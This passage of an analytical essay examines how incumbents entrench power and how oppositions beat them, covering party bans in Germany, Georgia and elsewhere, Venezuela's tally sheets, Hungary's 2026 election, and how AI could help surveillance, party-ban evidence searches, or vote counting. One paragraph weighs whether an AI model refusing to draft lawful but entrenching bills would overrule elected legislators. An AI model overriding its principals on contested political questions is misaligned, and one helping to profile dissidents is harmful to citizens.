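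The government's side has a respectable argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that courts should review claims of national security, but objects to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over lawful military uses. Voters chose the president and can remove him, but they have no such power over a company's managers. This argument is strong for ordinary military decisions but weaker when the use is surveillance of those same voters, which could affect their ability to remove the president.

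### Incumbents with a real majority

An incumbent with a real majority needs AI less, because more people are willing to help. Bukele could rely on his party's legislators, and Fidesz on its activists and rural mayors. Popular governments can usually fill their ministries with people who share their aims. AI could still supply skills their supporters lack, but it would not be replacing people who refused to cooperate.

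Such an incumbent's orders are also more often lawful. Fidesz used the legally required votes to change Hungary's electoral formula and replace its constitution, and Bukele's party ended El Salvador's presidential term limits in the same way. An AI that follows the law would have helped draft all of these measures. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered his department to include the phrase "any lawful use" in every AI contract. Under such a contract, if a government's majority can legalize domestic surveillance, it can expand what its suppliers have agreed to without renegotiating.

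Anthropic's constitution is meant to address some of these cases, because it treats entrenchment and escape from accountability as dangers even where the law permits them. But it would be hard to apply to measures such as Roosevelt's court bill or Mexico's judicial reform. A model that refused to draft such bills would be overruling elected legislators on a contested question, with less authority than a constitutional court has, while one that helped would in some cases be assisting entrenchment. Refusal is easier to justify for covert or plainly illegal acts, such as breaking into an opposition party's computers, and even a popular government may struggle to find people willing to carry out those acts.

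An incumbent's popularity can also fade, and as the chance of staying in office (π) falls, more officials have reason to refuse orders or leak. The condition for signing a petition against Chávez, T > πP, also applies to an official's decision to leak, with T now the value the official places on exposing an abuse. Szabó spoke out when most independent polls had Tisza ahead, and the case against him collapsed soon after the government fell. An obedient AI would keep following orders as the election approached, so AI would be most useful to an incumbent who once had a majority and is losing it.

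### Strikes and taxes

Citizens outside the government can also withhold their cooperation by going on strike, which has sometimes defeated seizures of power. In March 1920, right-wing officers took control of Berlin, but a general strike and civil servants' refusal to obey them brought them down in less than a week. Forethought argues that civil disobedience and strikes might lose their force if a government could replace workers with AI.

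Elected incumbents have survived large strikes without AI. In December 2002, managers and workers at Venezuela's state oil company joined a national strike to force Chávez from office. Oil production collapsed, but Chávez dismissed about 18,000 employees, nearly half the company's workforce, and restored much of the output within months with loyal workers, retired staff and contractors. The company never fully recovered the expertise it lost. AI that could do the desk work of engineers and managers would have reduced that loss and made the strike a weaker threat, but it could not have replaced the striking tanker crews. Until robots can do such physical work cheaply, automation would mostly weaken strikes by office workers.

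The argument about taxes is that rulers who need their citizens' money have to offer something in return, often a share in decisions. Taxes on personal income and social security contributions provide about half of tax revenue in the average rich country. If AI did most of the work, governments might collect much of that money from a few technology companies and have less reason to bargain with everyone else. Oil states are the nearest comparison. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found in 2011 that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. This evidence is too mixed to support a confident prediction about AI.

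In a competitive authoritarian regime, an incumbent still needs citizens' votes, whether or not it needs their labour or taxes. Strikes and tax resistance matter most once votes no longer decide who governs. If automation weakened these forms of resistance, it would mainly make a nearly complete entrenchment harder to reverse, and would do less to help an incumbent begin one.

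## Banning parties to protect democracy

An incumbent who still needs votes can try to remove the parties people would otherwise vote for. But some democracies also ban parties to protect elections. Militant democracy is the doctrine that a democracy may restrict parties that would abolish it, before they have the power to do so.

### From Loewenstein to the German Basic Law

Karl Loewenstein, a constitutional lawyer who had left Nazi Germany for the United States, set out the doctrine of militant democracy in two articles in 1937. He saw fascism more as a technique for gaining power than as a set of ideas. Fascist parties used free speech and seats in parliament to discredit democracy, and because they appealed to emotion, he doubted that argument alone could defeat them. He approved of the laws that several European democracies had passed in response, banning party militias, political uniforms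 and sometimes whole parties. He admitted that such laws could violate democratic principles, but thought the emergency justified them.

West Germany adopted the doctrine in Article 21 of its 1949 constitution, the Basic Law. Under the article, quoted in Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026), a party is unconstitutional if its aims or its supporters' behaviour show that it seeks to impair or abolish the free democratic basic order, or to endanger the country's existence. The federal government or either house of parliament can apply for a ban, and six of the eight Constitutional Court judges who hear the case must agree. The court has banned only two parties in 75 years.

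In 1952 West Germany's Federal Constitutional Court banned the Socialist Reich Party, a Nazi successor party that had won 11 per cent of the vote in Lower Saxony the year before. The judges defined the constitution's "free democratic basic order" to include human rights, independent courts and every party's right to compete and to oppose the government. They inferred the party's aims largely from its leaders' Nazi past, its top-down organisation and its members' statements.

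The Communist Party, banned in 1956, had won only 2 per cent in the previous federal election. The court held that a party could reject democratic principles in theory but could not take an actively aggressive attitude towards the existing order, even if it had no prospect of success.

The court abandoned that last point in 2017, when it ruled on the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD). An earlier case had collapsed in 2003 because the security services had informants in the party's leadership. This time the judges found that the NPD was working systematically towards an ethnically defined state that would violate human dignity. But they refused to ban it, holding that a party "seeks" to abolish democracy only if there is concrete and weighty evidence that it might succeed. The NPD had won 1.3 per cent of the vote in 2013 and had no seats in the federal parliament or any state parliament.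 Legislators then amended the Basic Law so that the court could cut off public money to a hostile party even if it was weak. In 2024 the court cut off funding to the NPD's successor for six years.

The Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party, is too strong to escape a ban on grounds of weakness. It won 21 per cent of the vote in the 2025 federal election and won the state election in Saxony-Anhalt in September 2026, where its candidate Ulrich Siegmund was due to stand for minister-president on 8 December. Any ban would therefore depend on proof of the party's aims. The domestic intelligence agency classified the whole party as extremist in May 2025, but in February 2026 a Cologne court largely granted the AfD's urgent application against the classification. dpa-AFX's *Bei der Innenministerkonferenz steht ein blauer Elefant im Raum* (2026) reports that the main hearing will begin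 on 10 March 2027.

By early December 2026 nobody had applied for a ban on the AfD. The federal and state interior ministers ended their conference on 4 December without agreeing on next steps (Knauth, *IMK ohne AfD-Beschluss*, 2026). Thuringia's Social Democratic interior minister, Georg Maier, considers an application a constitutional duty even if success is uncertain. His Christian Democratic counterpart in Saxony replies that the debate underestimates how much higher the threshold for a ban is (Deutschlandfunk, *Verpflichtung aus der Verfassung*, 2026). The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil rights group, concluded in June that the AfD was demonstrably unconstitutional, but Hans-Jürgen Papier, a former president of the Constitutional Court, says a ban has no chance (n-tv, *Ex-Verfassungsgerichtspräsident fordert Ende der AfD-Verbotsdebatte*, 2026).

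Under the 2017 test, the court cannot ban a party while it is weak, but banning it once it is strong takes away the choice of millions of voters.

### Would a ban protect democracy?

The case for party bans depends on four claims: some parties would end free elections, courts can identify them beforehand, a ban would stop them, and governments will not use bans against ordinary rivals.

Some parties do end free elections once they take office. The Nazis won 37 per cent of the vote in July 1932, and less than six months after Hitler became chancellor in 1933, they were Germany's only legal party. But radical parties do not always do what their opponents fear. Brothers of Italy, which has its roots in a party founded by former fascists, took office in 2022, and Italian elections have remained free. Supporters of bans answer that it is worse to tolerate a dangerous party than to ban a harmless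 one, because a democracy can reverse a ban but may not survive the dangerous party. This is a good reason for caution about a party that openly rejects elections, but a weaker one when the evidence is thin, because courts could then ban many harmless parties for each dangerous one.

The governments that have entrenched themselves since the 1990s are hard to reconcile with the claim that courts can identify such parties. Fidesz governed Hungary from 1998 to 2002, left office when it lost, and did nothing in its 2010 campaign that would have met the German test. Hugo Chávez was easier to identify because he led a failed coup in 1992, but Venezuela's president dropped the case against him and released him in 1994. Barring people from office for armed attacks on an elected government would have excluded Chávez but missed most of the others.

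Whether bans work is also uncertain. The Socialist Reich Party never recovered from its ban, but West Germany's economic growth may explain that equally well. The Weimar Republic banned the Nazi party after its attempted coup in 1923 and lifted the ban in 1925. Turkey's Constitutional Court banned the Islamist Welfare Party in 1998 and its successor, Virtue, in 2001. Politicians from both then founded the Justice and Development Party, which won the next election. The bans may have encouraged them to moderate their programme but did not keep them from power. In 2008 six of the court's 11 judges voted to ban the new party too, one short of the number required. Two years later, the party won the referendum that opened the judiciary to government loyalists.

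Governments can certainly abuse party bans, as Georgia's recent conduct suggests, so the claim that they will not do so depends on safeguards.

Even a ban imposed in good faith could be wrong in principle if Hans Kelsen was right to oppose defending democracy by force against a majority. He wrote in 1932 that democrats should remain faithful to their flag even when the ship is sinking. One reply is that most bans affect a minority, and the Nazis never won a majority in a free election. Another is that Kelsen's own defence of majority rule requires that a minority be able to become the majority later, and a party that would abolish elections threatens that possibility for everybody.

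But a ban also stops the party's voters from becoming a majority. The political theorist Alexander Kirshner argued in *A Theory of Militant Democracy* (2014) that even opponents of democracy have a legitimate interest in taking part in politics, so the state should restrict them only as far as necessary to protect other people's rights. In practice, the voters of a banned party should be free to support a new one that accepts elections. This is a reasonable answer to Kelsen, provided that the state allows the new party to compete.

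### Defensive and entrenching bans

The six cases in the table include bans on parties, the disqualification of one candidate and the annulment of an election.

| Case | Who acted | Target | Main ground | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, 1998 | Chief prosecutor and Constitutional Court | Welfare Party, which had led the government until 1997 | Support for Islamic law, and ambiguity about force | Party permanently, leaders for five years |
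| Spain, 2003 | Government and Supreme Court | Batasuna, a Basque opposition party | Links with the armed group ETA | Permanent, but a successor became legal in 2012 |
| Thailand, 2024 | Election commission and Constitutional Court | Move Forward, the largest party, in opposition | Campaign to amend the law on insulting the monarchy | Party permanently, leaders for ten years |
| Romania, 2024 | Constitutional Court | Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider | Online manipulation and hidden campaign spending | One election annulled, and Georgescu barred from the rerun |
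| France, 2025–26 | Prosecutors and criminal courts | Marine Le Pen, an opposition leader | Misuse of European Parliament funds | 45 months, 30 of them suspended, under appeal |
| Georgia, 2026 | 88 governing-party legislators and Constitutional Court | Five opposition parties | Alleged attempts to overthrow the constitutional order | Undecided |

The European Court of Human Rights unanimously upheld the ban on the Welfare Party in 2003. It asked whether there was plausible evidence of a sufficiently imminent danger to democracy, whether the leaders' acts and speeches were attributable to the party, and whether together they gave a clear picture of an undemocratic society that the party wanted. The judges held that a state may act before a party has taken power and begun to carry out its plans. They noted that Welfare was the largest party in parliament and that, according to one poll, it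 would win 67 per cent of the vote at an election about four years later. But the evidence consisted mostly of speeches, and the party had not used its year leading a coalition to introduce Islamic law.

The evidence of conduct was stronger in Spain. ETA had killed more than 800 people, and the Spanish courts banned Batasuna after finding that it was part of ETA's organisation. The European Court upheld the ban in 2009. After ETA ended its violent campaign, Spain's Constitutional Court allowed a successor party that rejected violence to compete. The Thai court, by contrast, dissolved Move Forward because it had proposed to change a law through parliament. If a court can dissolve a party for that, voters have no legal way to change the law.

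The court's independence matters at least as much as the wording of the legal test, because a packed court can find that almost any conduct meets the test. In Georgia, two new Constitutional Court judges took office on 5 October 2026. The next day, a four-judge chamber that included one of them referred a case seeking to ban five opposition parties to the full court, according to DFWatch's *Bid to ban five opposition parties moves to full Constitutional Court* (2026). The judge first assigned to the case had asked to withdraw, and resigned when the court refused. The Ukrainian news site European Pravda attributes this to fear of Western sanctions. The court has also rejected a request to define the standard of proof before it rules, so the parties do not know what they have to disprove (Apsny.ge).

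Georgian Dream says it is acting against parties that threaten the constitutional order, and it cites an opposition rally in October 2025 whose organisers called for a "peaceful revolution". Democracies can prosecute people who try to seize power by force. But according to the Bulgarian broadcaster BNT, the suit to ban the parties also lists as evidence that they took similar positions for years and that their leaders once held posts in the United National Movement, which governed until 2012. Another ground is their refusal to recognise the elected parliament, although one of the five parties still sits in it. Arab News' *Georgia's top court hears lawsuit to ban main opposition parties* reports that four of the five together won about 38 per cent of the vote in 2024.

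The suit leaves out smaller radical parties because they have no real chance of entering parliament. This resembles the German court's reason for sparing the NPD. But in Germany the test of a party's strength limits what an independent court may ban, while in Georgia the governing party uses it to choose its targets. European Pravda adds that the authorities refuse to register new parties, so if the parties in the suit are banned, their voters might have no party to vote for. Sputnik Georgia reports that the final hearing will be on 15 December, and the court must rule by 24 June 2027.

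A proportionate measure removes the danger while limiting voters' choice no more than necessary. Le Pen's case is about money rather than her opinions, and her party could nominate its president, Jordan Bardella, in her place. But the trial court's five-year ban took effect before any appeal, so she might have missed the 2027 election even if a later court had acquitted her. In July 2026 an appeals court upheld her conviction but shortened the ban to 45 months, 30 of them suspended, and she had already served the other 15 (Modern Ghana's *Appeal court upholds Le Pen conviction*). She declared her candidacy that evening and appealed again.

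The new appeal suspends the July ruling, and lawyers disagree about whether the five-year ban therefore applies again. France's highest criminal court has said it could rule by early April 2027, but the official list of candidates is due on 16 March, according to Causeur's *Candidate… sous réserve de la météo judiciaire*. If the court hasn't ruled by then, the Constitutional Council will have to decide whether she can stand.

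Romania went much further. After Georgescu came first in the first round with 23 per cent, the court cancelled the whole election two days before the run-off. The court relied heavily on declassified intelligence that voters and candidates could not properly test. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, later said that courts should not annul an election on classified intelligence alone. The decision did not entrench the governing parties, whose joint candidate failed to reach the run-off in 2025, but an incumbent who expected to lose could use the same method.

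Governments can often choose something milder than a ban. Before the vote in Saxony-Anhalt, Germany's federal parliament passed a bill that would allow the intelligence services to limit their cooperation with a state if it endangered vital security interests. The bill addresses one risk of an AfD government without excluding the party's voters. General rules, such as the term limit Tisza promised for Hungarian prime ministers, can also restrict a leader without requiring a judgement about anyone's opinions.

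It also matters whether the target is in office. A ban on a governing party cannot entrench that party, but it can protect powerful people whom nobody elected. In 1997, Turkey's generals pressed Welfare's prime minister to resign, months before the court banned the party. A ban is more suspicious when a government seeks it against the opposition, but even then it isn't always entrenchment. When Spain banned Batasuna, the party had won only about 10 per cent of the vote in the Basque Country, and the Spanish government still lost the next general election. Georgia's case is especially suspicious because the governing party applied to ban its main rivals and the court's independence is doubtful.

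### Searching every speech and post

AI could read every speech and post by a party's members and collect those that seem hostile to democracy. This would help an honest court see whether a remark was isolated or matched what the party's leaders repeatedly said. But a longer search will find a greater number of damaging remarks in any party, even a harmless one.

Suppose two parties each produce two million public statements. In the harmless party, one statement in 10,000 sounds hostile to democracy because somebody lost their temper or made a bad joke. In the dangerous party, 20 in 10,000 sound hostile. Human researchers can read a random sample of 5,000 statements from each party, while AI can read all two million. The table shows how many hostile statements each search would find on average.

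| Party | Rate per 10,000 | Found among 5,000 | Found among two million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1 | 0.5 | 200 |
| Dangerous | 20 | 10 | 4,000 |

If a court treated five hostile statements as proof, then with the human search it would wrongly condemn the harmless party less than once in 5,000 cases and identify the dangerous one about 97 per cent of the time. With the full search, both parties would have far more than five, so the court would need to consider the rate of hostile statements rather than the number, check who made them, and run the same search on other parties. A government that searches only its opponents can present 200 genuine quotations without showing how other parties compare.

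AI would make a ban easier to obtain where collecting proof is an obstacle, as in Germany. The NPD case took more than three years, and the judges examined the evidence closely. A captured court needs much less proof. Georgia's court agreed to hear the suit within about three weeks of receiving its latest version, according to Transparency International Georgia's *Ivanishvili MPs’ Lawsuit Seeking to Ban Political Parties Contravenes Article 23(3)*. AI could still make a weak case look thorough, which might help the government defend it abroad.

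The defence could use the same technology. The court refused one Georgian party's request for a month to prepare, and admitted only some of the videos and statements by Georgian Dream officials that the party submitted (The Messenger). AI could have helped the party's lawyers search such material in days, but the judges could still have excluded the rest.

AI's larger effect would be to make bans more complete. Banned parties have often survived by changing their names, as in Turkey and in Thailand, where Move Forward's legislators regrouped as the People's Party within days. To stop Batasuna from doing this, Spanish courts compared the names on local candidate lists with those on its earlier lists, and annulled more than 200 lists in 2003. AI could check every candidate in a country this way, and could also search their donations, old posts and personal contacts. This might have helped Spain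 enforce a defensible ban more accurately. In Georgia, where an opposition leader warns that a ban could bar hundreds of former candidates from politics, it could help officials reject any new party that attracted the same people.

AI would not change the legal steps needed to lift a ban, and a new government could often let the banned parties register again within weeks. But if AI had kept their politicians from regrouping, there might be no party able to win an election and form that government.

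## How oppositions have beaten entrenched incumbents

Entrenched governments sometimes lose elections if a serious challenger can still stand. Hern and Jacob's *When Do Autocratizing Incumbents Lose Elections?* counts 105 elections between 1995 and 2024 in which an incumbent who was weakening democracy sought re-election. The incumbent lost 30 of them. Incumbents lost 41 per cent of the elections in countries that were still democracies and 16 per cent of those in autocracies.

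### Do coalitions win elections?

The opposition's main difficulty is coordination. Its parties have to agree on candidates, and its supporters have to believe that enough other people will turn out. Kenya's president, Daniel arap Moi, won the 1992 election with 36 per cent of the vote because three rivals divided most of the rest. A voter who thinks the government is certain to win has little reason to queue at a polling station, and even less to put up a poster that might get her fired. If most opponents think this way, the government can win even when they outnumber its supporters.

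Howard and Roessler (2006), in *Liberalizing Electoral Outcomes in Competitive Authoritarian Regimes*, asked why some elections in such regimes produce a much less authoritarian government. They compared 50 elections from 1990 to 2002 statistically and examined Kenya in detail. Among the explanations they tested, the opposition's decision to form a coalition stood out. Kenya fits this finding, since Moi's party, KANU, beat a divided opposition in 1992 and 1997 and lost to a united one in 2002.

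But an opposition may unite because the incumbent is already weak, so that weakness could explain both the coalition and the victory. Moi had reached his term limit in 2002, and several of his ministers joined the opposition after he chose Uhuru Kenyatta as his successor. Arriola adds in *Multiethnic Coalitions in Africa* that money from rich backers helped the opposition's candidate, Mwai Kibaki, assemble his alliance. Asingo, who studied the same election, points out that nobody had systematically shown that unity caused KANU's defeat.

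*Opposition Coalitions and Democratization by Election* (Wahman 2012) examined 251 elections in 86 authoritarian countries between 1973 and 2004. It found that united oppositions were more likely to win, but also that parties were more likely to unite when they had a realistic chance of winning. The effect on democracy was short-lived.

Oppositions also unite when they are desperate, which would bias the comparison the other way. Feldman and McCoy (2024), in *Bet on Big-Tent Opposition Electoral Coalitions to Defeat Democratic Backsliding*, studied 80 elections against backsliding incumbents between 2013 and mid-2023. Oppositions won 50 per cent of the time with a full coalition, 13 per cent with a partial one and 23 per cent with none. Yet full coalitions were most common where backsliding was severe (a loss of at least 0.30 on V-Dem's liberal democracy index under the incumbent). A third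 of oppositions formed one there, compared with about a tenth where backsliding was mild. Every opposition in the severe group lost. Nobody has measured how far the two biases cancel out. The evidence supports uniting early, but it doesn't show that a coalition can win at any stage of backsliding.

Oppositions have now won in the severe group too. Poland had lost 0.42 on the index when its government fell in October 2023, and Hungary's government fell in 2026.

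### Nine elections compared

The table gives the challengers' share of the vote first and the incumbent side's second. The figures are rounded official results, except for Venezuela.

| Election | How the opposition coordinated | Vote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia 1998 | Five parties merged, three others stood separately | 58% combined to 27% | Took office |
| Serbia 2000 | 18 parties behind one candidate | 50% to 37% | Took office after mass protests |
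| Kenya 2002 | Two alliances behind one candidate | 62% to 31% | Took office |
| Malaysia 2018 | Four-party coalition, without the main Islamist party | 46% to 34% | Took office |
| Hungary 2022 | Six parties on one list | 34% to 54% | Lost |
| Turkey 2023 | Six parties and outside allies behind one candidate | 48% to 52% | Lost |
| Poland 2023 | Three lists, with joint candidates for the Senate | 54% combined to 35% | Took office |
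| Venezuela 2024 | One candidate | About two to one, on published tally sheets | Incumbent stayed |
| Hungary 2026 | One new party | 53% to 39% | Took office |

How much unity an opposition needs depends on the electoral system, which the incumbent may have written. Poland's lower house uses proportional representation, so three opposition lists could stand separately without wasting many votes, and conservative voters who disliked the left could support a centre-right list. Hungary's single-round districts put a divided opposition at a disadvantage, so six parties ran together in 2022. In Slovakia, Prime Minister Vladimír Mečiar changed the law a few months before the 1998 election so that each party in an alliance needed 5 per cent of the vote on its own. Five opposition parties got round this by merging into one.

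Unity can also drive voters away. The parties in Hungary's 2022 alliance had won about 46 per cent of the vote separately in 2018, but won only 34 per cent together. Many former supporters of Jobbik, which had begun on the far right, evidently would not vote for a list that included the Socialists. The choice of candidate matters too. In Serbia, the opposition's best organiser, Zoran Đinđić, stood aside for Vojislav Koštunica, who had fewer enemies. In Turkey, Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu ran even though the mayors of Istanbul and Ankara had better poll ratings, and a coalition partner briefly walked out because she wanted one of them to run instead.

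Several winning oppositions included people who had left the ruling camp. Mahathir Mohamad, who led Malaysia's opposition in 2018, had been prime minister for 22 years while leading the party he defeated. Kibaki had the support of former ministers of Moi's, and Péter Magyar had belonged to Fidesz. Defectors can reassure voters who distrust the old opposition, but politicians also tend to defect when they expect their party to lose.

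Opposition campaign methods spread from one country to the next. Bunce and Wolchik (2010), in *Defeating Dictators*, compared eleven postcommunist elections, five of which the opposition won, and interviewed participants. The winners usually followed what Bunce and Wolchik call the electoral model: a united opposition, drives to register voters and raise turnout, an energetic national campaign, opinion polls and an independent check on the count. Slovak activists advised Serbs, who later trained Georgians and Ukrainians, often with Western money.

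Levitsky and Way give campaigners less credit. They argue that competitive authoritarian regimes with close ties to the West democratised, while elsewhere the outcome depended on how well organised the ruling party and the state were. Slovakia, which wanted to join the European Union, fits their account at least as well. The two explanations are compatible, since Bunce and Wolchik's *Democratization by Elections?* also treats the regime's vulnerability as important. A good campaign can take advantage of a government's weakness, though it probably cannot cause that weakness.

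### Venezuela's tally sheets

Venezuela's opposition united behind one candidate in 2024 but still did not take office. María Corina Machado won its primary with more than 90 per cent of the vote, but the country's top court barred her from standing. The electoral authority then failed to register her replacement, citing a technical problem. The opposition settled on its third choice, Edmundo González, a little-known former diplomat.

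Venezuela had 30,026 voting machines for its 2024 election, according to MOE's *Review of tally sheets and electoral documents Venezuela 2024* (2024). Each machine prints a tally sheet when the polls close, and the parties' agents can take copies. The opposition asked supporters to stay at the polling stations until its agents had their copies, and it put scans online. ABC News' *Venezuela's opposition secured over 80% of crucial vote tally sheets* reports that the opposition had more than two thirds of the sheets by the next evening.

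The electoral authority announced that Nicolás Maduro had won by 51.2 per cent to 44.2. It never published results by polling station, claiming that hackers had stopped it. The Carter Center, an American group that the authority had invited to observe the election, concludes in *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* (2025) that the opposition's tally sheets showed a clear victory for González. The sheets covered 81.7 per cent of polling stations, and he led by about two to one.

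The missing sheets could hardly have changed the winner. González had a two-to-one lead in 81.7 per cent of polling stations. If stations were of similar size, that gives him 54.5 per cent of the national vote, and Maduro would have had only 45.5 per cent even if he had won every vote in the rest. The government called the opposition's sheets forgeries, but the head of the Carter Center's mission told diplomats that the ruling party's own agents had copies of the same records, according to CBS News.

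Serbia's opposition had similar evidence in 2000. Pop-Eleches and Robertson, in *Information, Elections, and Political Change*, write that important members of the elite began to desert Slobodan Milošević only after the opposition presented its own count. Strikes and huge crowds followed, and the police mostly stood aside. In Venezuela the security forces stayed loyal and arrested about 2,000 people, and González fled to Spain. Magaloni (2010) argues that an autocrat may accept defeat if a united opposition can credibly threaten to rebel. Proof of the result makes it easier for people to rebel together, but the threat is not credible if they expect soldiers to fire on them. American forces seized Maduro in January 2026, but power passed to his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, rather than to González.

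### Hungary in 2026

Magyar left Fidesz in February 2024, during the scandal over a presidential pardon for a man convicted of covering up child sexual abuse. He took over Tisza, a dormant party founded in 2020, and it won nearly 30 per cent of the vote in that June's European election. He refused to ally with the old opposition parties, and most of their supporters moved to him anyway. Tisza therefore had no coalition partners for Fidesz to divide and did not have to defend the Socialists' record.

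He also competed for the same voters as Fidesz. Earlier challengers had mostly come from the left, but Magyar campaigned as a patriotic conservative and claimed that Fidesz had betrayed its promises. Petsinis (2026) describes how he turned Viktor Orbán's attacks on a corrupt, distant elite against Orbán himself. Magyar gave right-wing Hungarians an alternative to Fidesz with policies close to their own. In Graham and Svolik's model, having such an alternative makes voters more willing to punish undemocratic conduct.

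The government had given voters reasons to look for an alternative. Political Capital reports that most voters had experienced falling living standards since autumn 2022, while growth stalled and health care, schools and transport deteriorated. The pardon damaged Fidesz's claim to protect families. Businesspeople outside Orbán's circle resented the contracts that went to those inside it, and the EU was withholding billions of euros over corruption and the rule of law.

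Magyar toured the country for two years and visited even very small settlements. Átlátszó's *Tisza beat Fidesz on its home turf* (2026) finds that Fidesz lost more than 200,000 votes in rural communities, more than in any other type of settlement. Tisza won almost 500,000 more votes there than the opposition alliance had in 2022. In one largely rural western district, the Fidesz candidate's share fell from 71 per cent to 48, though he narrowly kept the seat. The tour coincided with the economic decline, so these results don't show how much each contributed.

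Ésik argues that Orbán kept his base but was outvoted by people who had seemed permanently passive. Political Capital's estimates, made with 98.93 per cent of the vote counted, support only part of this, because they suggest that defections from Fidesz mattered as well as new voters. Fidesz's vote within Hungary fell from 2.8 million to between 2.2 and 2.3 million, a loss of about a fifth. Tisza won at least 3.1 million, about 1.1 million more than the 2022 alliance. Even if everyone who left Fidesz had switched to Tisza, roughly half of Tisza's gain would have come from elsewhere, including people who had not voted in 2022. Turnout was about 77 per cent, a record.

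### Why visible support mattered

Local party bosses in rural Hungary had power over public-works jobs, and opponents who kept quiet could easily believe that almost everyone else supported the government. Political Capital writes that Orbán's system depended on continually showing that it had a majority.

A simple example shows how such a belief can collapse. Suppose ten people in a village would like to put up an opposition sign. One will do it whatever the others do, another wants to see one sign first, another two, and so on up to nine. The first sign leads to the second, the second to the third, and soon all ten are up. If the person who wanted to see one sign wants to see two instead, only one sign goes up, although opinion in the village has hardly changed. If the villagers then meet one extra opponent at a rally, the other nine signs follow. The economist Timur Kuran used this kind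 of reasoning to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everybody.

Ésik similarly describes how Tisza signs appeared in the windows of ordinary houses, and people realised that neighbours who hadn't shown their views also disliked the government. They could already vote against Fidesz in secret, but the signs gave them reason to think their votes might remove it. Pop-Eleches and Robertson make the general point that voters are more willing to back a challenger who seems able to win.

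This explanation is plausible but hard to test. Ésik is a lawyer and democracy activist reporting what he saw, and economic anger could also have raised turnout. Independent polls had shown Tisza ahead for months, yet he admits that he and many other observers did not dare believe them. People evidently have to believe information about others' opinions before it changes their behaviour, and they may trust what they see in a neighbour's window more than a poll.

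### What an incumbent could learn from AI

If AI could estimate people's politics from government records, it might also reveal discontent that they hide from their neighbours. In the village example, a government that could identify the person willing to put up the first sign would only have to deter that person to prevent any signs from appearing. Intimidation could therefore take less effort and be much less visible.

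AI could also help a government find challengers before they become well known. In Guatemala in 2023, the authorities disqualified four reformist candidates but overlooked Bernardo Arévalo, who was polling below 5 per cent. He reached the run-off and won. A system that tracked how his support was spreading might have spotted him sooner. Such a system would have helped Fidesz less, because Magyar became famous within weeks of leaving the party.

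An incumbent could use AI to search the speeches, posts and intercepted messages of an opposition coalition's members for the disagreements most likely to split it. Turkey's opposition coalition nearly broke up over its choice of candidate two months before the 2023 election, and a well-timed leak might have split it. A single party like Hungary's Tisza has fewer such disagreements to exploit, though its leaders can also quarrel.

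None of this helps a leader who rejects bad news, and the ruling camp in Hungary openly ridiculed the pollsters who forecast its defeat.

### Repression, concessions or an early election

An incumbent who does see discontent early can repress it or try to appease it. The political scientist Michael Miller argues that elections in autocracies reveal what people want and so lead to policy concessions (*Research Interests*). In a 2015 paper, he found that autocratic governments spent more on education and welfare after their parties did badly in elections. With AI, these governments could learn what people want before the vote.

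*Surviving Elections*, by Emilie Hafner-Burton, Susan Hyde and Ryan Jablonski, finds that government violence before an election helps incumbents win but makes mass protest afterwards more likely, and with it a resignation, coup or new election. Voters also seem to punish attacks they can see. Hern and Jacob find that the visibility of an incumbent's attacks on democracy is linked to defeat, while the number of institutions attacked is not. Arresting a politician is much more visible than packing a court. When Turkish police arrested Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, in March 2025, days before his party was due to nominate him for president, hundreds of thousands of people protested.

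Whether an entrenched government responds to discontent with concessions or pressure probably depends on what people are unhappy about. A government can repair a road or reopen a clinic cheaply, and AI could identify the places where doing so would win the most votes. Falling living standards are harder to fix, because that takes money as well as information. If people object to corruption or to the capture of the courts, a government cannot satisfy them without giving up some of what keeps it in power. The EU would have released much of Hungary's money in return for such changes, but Orbán did not make enough of them. An entrenched incumbent would therefore probably use AI to make cheap concessions to many people and put quiet pressure on a few organisers.

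Concessions are not bad in themselves, since democratic governments also try to find out what voters want. The danger is that the government would respond only to people who threatened its hold on office, and would know whom it could safely ignore.

A government that detects discontent early could also hold the election before the discontent spreads. *The Global Incumbency Advantage* (Descamps, Marx and colleagues, 2026) finds that in less democratic regimes, incumbents' advantage comes mainly from manipulating the fairness and timing of elections. Erdoğan brought Turkey's 2019 elections forward to June 2018 and won, less than two months before the currency crashed. Better forecasts would make such timing easier wherever the incumbent controls the election date.

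### What AI could do for an opposition

Challengers usually have less money than incumbents. González's campaign relied heavily on volunteers, and Kibaki needed help from wealthy friends. AI could draft leaflets, answer voters' questions, analyse polls and plan a tour, which would help new parties without staff the most. It could also compare possible candidates or test whether a joint list would lose voters, as Hungary's did in 2022, but it could not make a party leader accept the answer. It also would not replace visits, which Political Capital judges were more effective than Fidesz's propaganda.

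The tools an opposition uses to organise can also expose its supporters. In November 2025, the personal data of about 200,000 users of Tisza's mobile app appeared online. Tisza still won, but an incumbent with powerful AI could quickly build something like Venezuela's Maisanta program from such a list.

Checking the count is a more promising use of AI, because software can already do much of it. PBS reports that the Associated Press extracted data from 96 per cent of the tally sheets released by the Venezuelan opposition, and that the other images were too poor to read. Those sheets were printed by machine, but many countries still fill in theirs by hand. AI that read handwriting reliably could add up tens of thousands of forms on election night and flag altered figures or impossible turnouts. An opposition that could prove its victory before the official announcement would have a better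 chance of persuading officials not to falsify the result.

But people would still have to obtain the forms, often from polling stations where officials wanted them to leave. A government could also use AI to forge convincing forms and claim that the opposition's were the fakes. Signed copies held by several parties, with security codes that anyone can check, would make that harder.

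## What a new government can undo

An election can remove an entrenched incumbent in a day, but the judges, managers and laws the incumbent put in place remain. Fidesz in Hungary and Law and Justice in Poland both lost to opponents who promised to restore democracy. The new governments faced similar problems but had very different means of solving them.

### How often countries recover

*When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) looks for declines in democracy between 1900 and 2022 that turned into recoveries. It counts a decline as reversed if V-Dem's electoral democracy index falls by at least 0.1 and then rises by at least 0.1, and the rise starts within five years of the end of the fall. The five-year limit excludes recoveries that have little to do with the decline before them, such as Ghana's, which began in 1992, more than ten years after its 1981 coup.

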